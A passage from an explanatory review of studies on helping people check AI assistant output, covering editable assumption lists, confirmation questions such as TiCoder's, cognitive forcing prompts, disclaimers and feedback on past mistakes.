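The researchers chose six tasks on which the AI failed every time without help, each with two problems to fix. In one task, the AI overlooked sub-brands when asked for the top-rated Nivea products. Analysts declared a task finished with a problem still in it in 31 of 108 attempts. They needed 13 hints with the chat version, 10 with the whole-task version and 8 with the step-by-step version, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). Analysts felt significantly more in control with both editable versions and found it easier to check the results. All three versions showed assumptions, so the experiment didn't test whether a list is better than no list.

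Being able to edit the assumptions may have led some people to read them more critically. One analyst said that with the fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

The model occasionally ignored an edited assumption, and changing an early step erased the analyst's edits to later ones. Some analysts avoided making changes for this reason. One suggested that the tool mark the parts a change would invalidate and leave the rest alone. The premise therefore holds only if an edit reliably changes the result and leaves the user's other changes intact. The whole-task version also left people feeling more overwhelmed than the chat version did.

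### Asking the user to confirm one item

A list leaves the user to decide what to examine. The assistant could instead deliver the finished work and ask the user to confirm the one assumption that matters most. The best evidence for this comes from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. They gave 15 programmers three tasks, each with five AI-written programs, and asked which program, if any, was correct. For each task, participants used a different one of three assistants:

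| What the assistant did first | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Showed all five programs immediately | 40% |
| Asked whether two example results were right | 84% |
| Asked for the right result in two examples | 64% |

The second and third assistants then removed any program that conflicted with the programmer's answers. Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001). That improvement doesn't come from the questions alone, because correct answers left programmers with only three or four programs to compare.

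People found it easier to confirm a result than to supply one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right result is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed result of 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the result answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip a question, because a wrong confirmation removes every correct program.

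Their full system, TiCoder, chooses its questions by running many candidate programs on the same examples. For each example, it separates the programs that agree with the proposed result from those that don't. The example's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. An example that splits five programs into two and three scores 2/3, while one that splits them into one and four scores 1/4. The system asks about the example with the highest score, because either answer will remove a large share of the programs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a user who asks for the elements that two lists share. By rejecting one proposed result, the user shows that repeated elements should appear only once.

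The sales assistant could use a concrete case in the same way. It might ask below the table, "Should an order from 15 October count towards last quarter?" A user who wants July to September would say no, and one who wants August to October would say yes. If the question raised *d*, the chance that the user catches the wrong quarter, from 0.8 to 0.95, it would reduce the expected loss by another 0.2 × 0.15 × 240, or 7.2 minutes. Answering would take a few seconds, and users who ignored the question would still have their table. The 0.95 is invented, and no experiment has tested this kind of question on people's own requests. Like shading, a question about one item could also make the others look safe.

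Other ways of making people stop and think have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing an AI's plan and draft. People given prompts about assumptions judged the work most accurately and over-relied on it least. These differences were significant only when compared with people given what-if prompts, who did worst on both measures. The experiment suggests that the kind of prompt matters, but it doesn't show that prompts about assumptions are better than no prompts.

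An AI could also argue for the alternative to its assumption. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments. The sales assistant could add a reason to doubt its choice of quarter, such as "Your file has a column called FY, which may mean you use fiscal quarters".

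General warnings and open-ended chat look less promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 400 people received a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in some settings, but in general none made people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after poor decisions. In the small think-aloud study from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

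Showing people their past mistakes may help them check more effectively. In the study of hidden defects, programmers saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 92%, but more of the checks exposed the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain. Programmers also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that the effect of a single reminder to be careful may wear off after one success.
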